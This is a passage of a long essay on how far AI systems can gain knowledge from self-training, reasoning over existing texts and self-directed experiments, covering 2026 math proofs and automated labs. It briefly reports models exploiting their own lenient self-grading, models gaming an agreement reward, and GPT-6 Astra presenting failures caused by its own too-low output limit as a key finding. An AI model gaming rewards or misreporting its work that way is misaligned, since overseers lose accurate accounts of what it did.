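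Several of the other experiments support the same conclusion. Intuitor raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic from 0.2% to 71%. Before training, the model had mostly produced repetitive text, and it is hard to believe that it learned arithmetic from its own confidence. Song and colleagues found that part of their first-round gains came from the model putting more answers in the required format. Finally, He and colleagues trained a model towards its own majority-vote answers on 32 problems, chosen because those answers were almost always wrong, but its scores on other tests still rose.

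A higher test score is weak evidence that a reward taught a model anything. A fair experiment would compare the reward with a random one and test several model families, because they react differently. He et al. found that Qwen models, which most of these studies used, withstand this kind of training much better than Llama models.

Saying that the method only draws out existing ability may understate its effect. On one set of competition problems, the trained model of Zuo and colleagues averaged over 20 points more than the original model had scored by majority vote, so training did more than make the original model's most common answer to each problem more frequent. Practice on some problems probably improved the model's reasoning on others, which then changed the votes. A model with a lot of unused ability could improve considerably this way, but none of these experiments shows a model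 gaining new unused ability to replace what training draws out.

### Models that set their own problems

Some systems also write their own questions. He and colleagues describe R-Zero, in which one model sets problems and another solves them. The first model gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on whichever answer it gives most often. This is a sensible way to choose problems, but it favours those where the solver's answers are most divided, and nothing corrects the solver when its most common answer is wrong.

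Absolute Zero also starts without problems or solutions written by people, but it establishes the right answers by running code. For example, the model might write a short program, choose an input and try to predict the output. Running the program shows whether the prediction was right, so the model can't raise its reward by agreeing with itself.

Both systems count as self-improvement under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which allows outside verifiers as long as the process runs without continuous human supervision. A system can therefore be called self-improving whether the model or an outside verifier judges its answers. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside tool to majority voting, so that the tool can overturn a popular wrong answer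 before training rewards it.

Running code shows whether a model solved the problem it set itself, but not whether the problem was worth solving, so the model could keep writing programs that teach it nothing useful.

An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the judge doesn't always have to be a separate program. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model grade its own solutions. After about 200 steps the grades became less accurate, as the model learned to exploit its own leniency. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. The researchers group this method with outside checks, although the model itself did the grading. The method worked because the model could already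 do the arithmetic needed to check a solution, and because it graded each solution by whether the numbers reached the target, not by how often it gave that answer.

### Facts a model recognizes but cannot recall

The trivia results suggest that introspection is of little use for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a partial exception in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell a true answer from a false one before they could produce the true answer themselves, much as a person may recognize a name they can't recall.

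When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition faded more slowly. So a model may still hold traces of knowledge that an ordinary question doesn't bring out. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize the answer for the least documented events. They could recognize it for events with more coverage, and could also recall it when there was even more coverage.

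A model has a harder time exploiting this alone, because nobody gives it the right answer to recognize. Suppose it comes up with the right name in 1% of its tries, and accepts 90% of right names and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, it accepts 9 right names and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted names are right. Its own wrong guesses may be especially hard to reject, since it already found them plausible. This may be why Song and colleagues saw almost no gain on trivia. A list of candidates from a search engine or database would let the model use far more of what it recognizes.

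Recognition is also a poor guide to whether a fact is out of date. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, without stating that the old answer had become false, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both as correct.

### Knowing what it knows

Even if a model can't correct its answers, identifying the doubtful ones would help. Researchers call a model well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Such a model could spend its effort on the doubtful answers or ask for help with them. But calibration describes a group of answers, so it doesn't identify which of the answers given with 70% confidence are wrong.

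Training on agreement can ruin this kind of self-knowledge, because it makes the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to use agreement to improve it instead. Their models wrote tasks meant to be within or beyond their own abilities, judged eight times whether they could do each one, and earned a reward when the judgements agreed.

The two models' scores rose from 56 to 63 and from 62 to 68 out of 100 on an outside test of judging whether questions can be answered. Their consistency about their own abilities also improved, from 34% to 43% and from 39% to 48%, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded consistency. Progress nearly stopped after 25 to 30 rounds. The models also learned to use certain words that made agreement more likely, so Kale and Dhami had to filter out tasks that exploited this.

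Introspection in the strict sense means that a model can observe its own internal states, not just reread its answers. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by finding the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, adding it artificially while the model was working, and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and it rarely reported one when there was none. So models have some access to their own states, but it is unreliable. Detecting a planted concept is also different from detecting a false belief, which a model may be unable to tell apart from a true one.

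### Contradictions and missing facts

A model can find some of its errors by comparing its answers with one another. If it answers that river A is longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, at least one answer must be wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which, but the model may be able to identify the mistake using river lengths or a map it learned in training. Rephrasing a question can also produce a fact that was missing from the answer to the usual wording.

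Checking for consistency can't catch a mistake that fits everything else the model has learned. For example, the old, mistaken theory of stomach ulcers fit most of the medical literature in 1980.

A model can't check its answers about some facts because it has no information about them. If it has never encountered last night's lottery numbers or anything that depends on them, a majority vote over a thousand attempts will only produce its most common guess. A model that is good at detecting gaps in its information could identify that answer as a guess, but it would still have to look the numbers up.

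## How much can be worked out without new observations?

Unlike lottery numbers, theorems can be worked out without new observations, because they follow from axioms and definitions. Mathematics is therefore where computation is most likely to produce knowledge. In 2026, it produced new results on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can. The proof lets a smooth outside force push the fluid, which the official prize problem permits. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

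Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Live Science put the number of agents at about 10,000. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total.

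People disagree about how much the system relied on human ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of several AI models before making a breakthrough on 15 August. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first told him that its model had received only the problem statement. It then emerged that a team had tried several approaches and had started the model on easier problems. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's sessions with its coding tool, and got no answer. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

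Even on OpenAI's account, the system built on earlier work. Buckmaster credits the strategy of using an outside force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blow-ups in related equations with rougher forces. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, whoever deserves the credit. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, with a proof that needs no outside force (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

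### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's next release came closer to showing what a model can do without guidance. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, an October post on Don't Worry About the Vase, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on more than 370, or about 9%.

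That percentage depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose, and "progress" can mean much less than a solution. The model might also have made progress on some of the other 91% with a second attempt or a hint. Still, the skill of a few users can't easily explain several hundred advances from single prompts.

The checking was uneven. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code. That leaves some 400 manuscripts that people have to check by reading. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. A proof checker catches this kind of error at once, but a model can miss it when rereading its own work. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the 722 papers, because a day is far too short to read that much mathematics.

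### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. A smooth formula, the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, gives a figure about 1,700 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, beyond the first few thousand numbers, the formula is never wrong by more than

√x × ln x / 8π

which is about 26,000 when x is one billion. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis in trillions of cases, so most mathematicians already believed it. But no number of successful cases proves a statement about infinitely many.

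On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, and came without a readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Unlike most of the October results, this one took months of expert guidance. Anthropic had reported earlier that Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but extended mathematicians' earlier ideas to produce a new result on a related problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's account of what followed. Its timeline runs from one of the results that OpenAI posted on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

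The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a simpler version of the problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so m times over, as (x − 3)² does twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions, then mN ≤ d, so

N ≤ d/m

Raising the multiplicity m without raising the degree as fast gives a tighter limit. For polynomials, mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but they can't differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge guided the work with Claude to a promising analogy, and the two then imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced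 me near the finish line".

It is hard to divide the credit for new theorems between the AI and the skill of the person using it. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, says Alpöge has perhaps been more successful than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI. It attributes this partly to skill and partly to better models and more computing power, but does not estimate the proportions.

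Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that a week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it around 2035, and as recently as July they expected it in the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were out of date, but the error is still a reason to distrust confident claims about what can't be worked out by thought alone.

### What the checks established

A proof that nobody has read needs unusually good checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers tested four things within a day:

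1. The statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

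In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis already followed from them before anyone knew it, just as Cole's factors were fixed before he found them.

Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An AI that had only the axioms would have had to rediscover much of that work before it could find the proof.

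Further computation then shortened the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is meant to explain the argument in classical terms, but its draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

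### How close this comes to a closed system

Schaul had imagined a closed system that proves the Riemann hypothesis with only a proof checker to correct it. The real systems also had a proof checker, but none was closed from the start.

| System | What it started with | Human help along the way | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaul's thought experiment | An agent that can read and write mathematics, and a collection of theorems and conjectures | None | Proof checker |
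| Navier–Stokes, September | A model trained on human text | A team set the problems; Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute the rest | Lean |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | A model trained on human text | Mostly one prompt per problem | Lean for about 45%, readers for the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A model trained on human text, and one of OpenAI's October results | Months of work with an expert | Lean, with several independent checkers |

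These results show that a model that starts from human mathematics can prove theorems no person had proved, without any new measurement of the world. For mathematics, this confirms the main claim of those who think computation can produce knowledge. The results don't show that an AI could rebuild mathematics from axioms the way AlphaZero learned chess from its rules.

The timeline of the Riemann proof also resembles Schaul's list of lemmas, in which each result makes later ones easier. An AI's result in October helped another AI and a mathematician in November. But Alpöge recognized how the October result could be used, so the process still depended on a person.

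Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most questions outside mathematics and computing have no such test. The known facts rarely settle the answer to these questions, but they may still suggest one.

### Papers that nobody had read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that combining published findings can produce a hypothesis no one has published. In people with Raynaud's disease, cold triggers attacks in which the blood vessels in the fingers tighten. Papers on the disease linked it to thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to constrict. Swanson found that the two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and suggested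 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Researchers now call this literature-based discovery. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, a reader of both can propose a link between A and C. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits the information that can be extracted from the whole collection of papers, and two papers together can carry information about a question that neither carries alone.

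In 1989, DiGiacomo and colleagues tested Swanson's suggestion on 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. These results support Swanson's idea, but the group was very small.

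The trial was necessary because most links of this kind turn out to be wrong. Suppose there are 5,000 drugs and 5,000 diseases, and one in every 10,000 of the 25 million possible pairs is a treatment that works. A program that reads the literature flags 80% of the pairs that work and 1% of the others, so its list contains 2,000 real treatments and about 250,000 false ones. The chance that a pair works is about one in 126 on this list, up from one in 10,000 overall. That greatly helps someone choosing what to test, but a doctor who prescribed from the list would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

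### What AI has found in existing papers

Language models can read far more papers than Swanson could, and some of their successes have been simple retrieval. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the site's label "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, rather than producing new mathematics.

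A 2025 case from the University of Pennsylvania is closer to Swanson's work. David Fajgenbaum's team used a program to rank about 4,000 existing drugs as treatments for a form of Castleman disease, a rare and often fatal immune disorder. Adalimumab, a common arthritis drug, ranked first. A patient who had been about to enter hospice care took it and was still in remission almost two years later. One patient without a comparison group can't show how often such predictions succeed, but anyone able to connect the existing evidence could have come up with the idea.

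Google's AI co-scientist, a research assistant built from several copies of the Gemini model, produced a more famous example the same year. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days it proposed that they use tails from different viruses, which Penadés's group had spent years establishing but had not yet published. However, the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had already reported that the DNA takes tails from viruses. It still had to make a new inference, but a much smaller one than the first headlines suggested. Penadés also knew the answer was right only because his group had done the experiments.

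Individual successes don't show how often predictions fail. Luo and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took summaries of recent studies, wrote a second version of each with a changed result, and asked models and neuroscientists to pick the real one. The models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

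Choosing between two results takes one bit of information. By the measure used for the coin report, the models, which were right 81% of the time, had about 0.30 of that bit, and the experts, who were right 63% of the time, had about 0.05. The models had therefore extracted much more from earlier papers than the experts had, but they still lacked about 70% of the information each experiment would provide. Choosing between two results is also easier than thinking of the right experiment, and a model may sometimes choose correctly only because the altered summary reads oddly.

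### Models trained only on old text

Another test is to train a model on text from before a certain date and see whether it reaches discoveries that people made later.

Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) did this for materials science in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a simple model on the summaries of 3.3 million papers. The model gave every word a position, with words used in similar contexts close together. The researchers then looked for materials whose names lay close to the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but which no paper had yet described that way.

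To test the method, the researchers repeated the training using only papers published before various past years. The top 50 suggestions were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within the next five years. This is a weak comparison, because many random materials could never work. The suggestions were about three times as likely to be studied as materials that had at least one suitable electrical property.

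The test measures whether people later studied the suggested materials, not whether the materials performed well, so a model could do well by predicting which materials would become fashionable to study. But the suggestions often came years before the research, so at least some of the knowledge needed to choose them was already in print.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Models with suitable training data exist. In 2025 Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for historical research trained on text up to 1913, 1929 and later dates. They have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, while Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion. If a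 model of this size failed to discover general relativity, the cause might be poor training rather than a lack of clues in the old text.

Success would be hard to interpret too. Misdated scans and modern introductions to old books can leak later knowledge into the training text. The researchers also know the answer, so their questions may steer the model towards it. And a model could generate a thousand theories of gravity, including Einstein's, without any basis for preferring his, so a fair test would have to count the wrong theories that the model rated just as highly.

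### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) makes the boldest claim about how little evidence a great mind would need. In his story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second, or about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. The people of this Earth are so much cleverer than we are that Einsteins are common. After studying the pattern for ten years, they work out that it may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture shows small movements that fit this theory. A third lets them correct their laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

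Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

The argument rests on counting bits. Before seeing any evidence, an ideal reasoner assigns a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ to a theory that takes k bits to write down, so simpler theories start out more probable. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Ten bits can therefore narrow them by a factor of about 1,000, and 1,000 bits can in principle pick out a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down. A small webcam frame has 640 × 480 pixels with 24 bits each, so three frames contain about 22 million bits. Even if 99% of that is repetition, 220,000 bits remain,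 and the basic laws of physics may take far fewer to write down.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be worked out from existing observations. Repeated information adds nothing, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that people assume the limit is close to what humans achieve, when it may be enormously higher.

### What the frames leave open

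The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, granting that a few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two pictures, an AI could infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions. A third picture could show that the apple is speeding up. But each new frame adds less information, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

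The frames also fit many explanations other than gravity. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away, so an AI that prefers simple explanations has little reason to choose it.

Two apples in the same picture would even seem to count against Newton, because they fall side by side without moving towards each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

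F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds this force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, which no webcam would record by accident. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

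The difference between Newton and Einstein is just as far out of reach. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, while one pixel may cover a millimetre. The rule for updating on evidence shows why the number of bits in the picture doesn't help:

odds after = odds before × P(frames if Einstein is right) / P(frames if Newton is right)

If both theories predict the same picture, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. If Newton's theory takes 20 fewer bits to write down, it starts out ahead by about a million to one, and those odds stay the same after three frames or three million. The frames may contain 22 million bits about the apple, the light and the camera, but they contain almost no information about which theory is right.

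titotal ends with a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the essay are computer graphics, and the programs that made them contain neither theory of gravity.

### What defenders reply

One reply is that Einstein's theory might be more likely than Newton's even before the AI sees any pictures. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line, and a mind as familiar with curved space as we are with flat space might find it at least as simple as Newton's law. Newton's theory looks simpler partly because it is easier to calculate with, but that doesn't make it shorter to state. titotal answers that facts about light and electricity led Einstein to his theory, and that an AI with three pictures would lack those facts. Nobody has settled which theory is shorter from first principles. But if Einstein's is, its advantage comes from the assumption that nature is simple, not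 from the pictures of the apple.

Defenders also say that the apple's existence is evidence about physics, in addition to the way it falls. Apples depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum physics, so an ideal reasoner could ask which simple laws allow apples to exist. This could in principle draw much more from each picture, but in practice it would mean simulating a vast number of possible universes, and Yudkowsky himself describes the ideal version as requiring infinite computing power. The reasoner would also have to work out that it is looking through a camera at a real object and not at an animation. Describing the camera, the planet and the apple may take many more bits than describing the laws of physics.

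A third reply is to drop the claim about three frames but maintain that much can be inferred from little data. Astronomers work out what distant stars are made of from faint light, which would have looked impossible two centuries ago. A real AI would also have libraries and databases, as titotal agrees. But astronomers can interpret starlight because other people measured the light of known substances in laboratories. A superintelligence could probably learn much more than we have from existing measurements, though it would still depend on someone having measured the right thing.

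Yudkowsky mainly claims that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal mainly denies that the AI could have grounds to believe it. Both can be right, and much of the disagreement comes from treating the two questions as one. The accelerating spaceship that titotal lists as a rival explanation is close to the idea Einstein started from, that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A falling apple might well suggest the theory to a mind that already knew the mathematics, but it wouldn't be evidence enough to determine whether the theory was true.

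### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1820s, the recorded positions of Uranus no longer fitted the orbit that Newton's law predicted. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the difference. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place on his first night of searching.

In 1859 Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly too fast, and he again proposed an unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Several observers thought they had seen it, but it does not exist. His reasoning was as careful as before and the records were good, but observation confirmed the first prediction and not this one.

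Old records of Mercury's motion did give grounds to prefer one theory of gravity to another. Newton's physics left about 43 arcseconds a century of that motion unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity produces this amount. The records were enough because astronomers had measured the one planet on which the difference between the theories was large enough to see. General relativity also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's physics suggested. No existing record could confirm that, so in 1919 two British expeditions sailed to Brazil and to an island off West Africa to photograph an eclipse.

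## Can self-directed research supply what the record lacks?

The astronomers of 1919 sailed to an eclipse because it was one of the few events for which Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted observably different results. A webcam could have recorded falling apples for centuries without showing which theory was right. An AI that chose its observations as well as those astronomers did could fill gaps in the human record that it couldn't fill by reading and reasoning alone.

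### What a chosen test is worth

Suppose a compound kills cells above a certain concentration but not below it. A researcher wants to find this threshold to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows only whether the cells died. The researcher first tests 0.5. If the cells die, the threshold is below 0.5, so the next test is at 0.25. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests the range is 1/1,024 of its original width.

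Someone who has to learn from random examples, such as the concentrations that other people happened to use, needs far more of them than someone who can choose each test. With n random examples, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is about 1/n away on average, so the remaining range is about 2/n. Narrowing the range to a thousandth of its original size takes about 2,000 random examples. Narrowing it to a millionth takes about two million, compared with 20 chosen tests.

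The random examples are just as accurate, but the researcher could have predicted most of the results. After 1,000 of them, the remaining range is about 0.002 wide, so the next example has about a 1 in 500 chance of falling inside it. A test in the middle of the range always gives one full bit of information. Zenil's experiment with hidden rules showed a milder version of this effect: the program found every rule only when it received digits from the positions where it was least certain.

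However clever the learner, nine tests would not be enough. Nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, which can't distinguish 1,000 positions.

### Noise, cost and time

Real tests sometimes give the wrong result. If this happens 10% of the time, the halving method has only a 35% chance of getting ten correct results in a row, and one early error confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance to 92% but requires 50 tests. Even the best possible method needs about 19 tests on average, because a result that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, like the witness's report of the coin. If results are right only 60% of the time, the best method needs about 340 tests.

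The cost of testing matters more in biomedicine than in mathematics, where an AI can check a huge number of candidates at almost no expense. Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

Halving also forces the researcher to wait for each result before choosing the next test. Running several tests at once is faster but requires more tests in total.

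| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Time if a round takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 years |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 years |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1 year |

A rich developer can therefore avoid most of the waiting, but not the last year. Some experiments take as long as the process they study. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years takes 20 years, unless researchers know an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts the outcome. Silver and Sutton described such delays as a natural brake on self-improvement.

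The example also assumes that the researcher already knows what to vary. In 1980, a stomach specialist could have measured the effect of acid on ulcers very precisely without discovering that bacteria cause many of them.

### Laboratories that plan their own experiments

Google's Co-Scientist, the system that proposed how DNA spreads between bacteria, also suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the evidence comes from laboratory tests on cancer cells. Expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments to run first. Laboratory tests are an early step, since many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

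Robin, a system of several AI agents from the research organization FutureHouse, also interpreted results and planned the next round of experiments. It read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested drugs that might help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People tested them, Robin analysed the data and proposed more candidates, and the second round pointed to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. Follow-up tests supported the idea, though not yet in patients. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) reviews Robin, Co-Scientist and an AI-designed set of antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus, and notes that people chose the problem and carried out the physical experiments in every case.

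A Google prototype uses a robot for the physical work as well. Google Research introduced it in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, and 张 (2026), a Chinese science reporter, describes how it works in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. The AI designs molecules, plans an experiment, sends instructions to a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and changes its next designs. Software tracks the robot arm and the liquid in each well, and checks for problems such as collisions before the robot moves.

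In one screen, the system was looking for molecules that recognize myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. It appeared to have found a better one until a control (a comparison test to help rule out other causes of a signal) showed that the molecule did not recognize myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. It probably would not have found this mistake by rereading its own designs. Scientists still review the system's designs, check its experimental plans and supervise the robot.

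Other laboratories are automating more of the work. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, the robot scientist Eve now uses language models to pick questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results, as Wik reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). A Chinese news article, 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), reports that a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological work. The title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests that the equipment still needs people.

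All this produces new information, but slowly. In November, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 tested proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). A yes-or-no result that is positive 11% of the time carries half a bit of information on average, so the 322 results carry about 160 bits. The larger Qwen3 model in Greene's compression experiment would need about that many bits to store 270 characters of news. But the results were in nobody's training data, and 287 of them are failures of a kind that laboratories seldom publish.

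### What an experiment confirms

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls physical experiments their strongest available check, but adds that a system can report only what its sensors can detect. For example, a binding test can show that a protein attaches to its target, but not why it attaches or whether the protein is new.

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, illustrates the difference. In 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, but other chemists disputed what the measurements meant and whether anyone had made the materials before. In January 2026 the developers corrected their statements about both the novelty of the materials and the success of the syntheses, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

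### Research judgement

An AI that runs its own research also has to decide which experiments are worth doing. Epoch AI tests this by giving models tasks from its own work and grading them by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

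Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so if the October and November rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in a month. The test is small, with only 11 tasks in the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

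Relying on first attempts is a serious weakness in an AI that chooses its own observations. The ten tests for the threshold work only because each one depends on the results of the earlier tests.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar behaviour in two agents given days to work on open research questions. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats to their findings and carried on. Both left more than half of their budget unspent. In July, an Epoch AI test based on a complex board game also suggested that models struggle to learn from experience.

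AI may be weakest at choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite a more favourable analysis, which concluded that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. These results are hard to reconcile without a common measure of judgement. Scoring an experiment on a given question is easier than scoring the choice of question, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

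### Forethought's argument

Even if AI is poor at learning from few examples, it might be able to invent a better way to learn. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, bases its argument on this possibility in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026).

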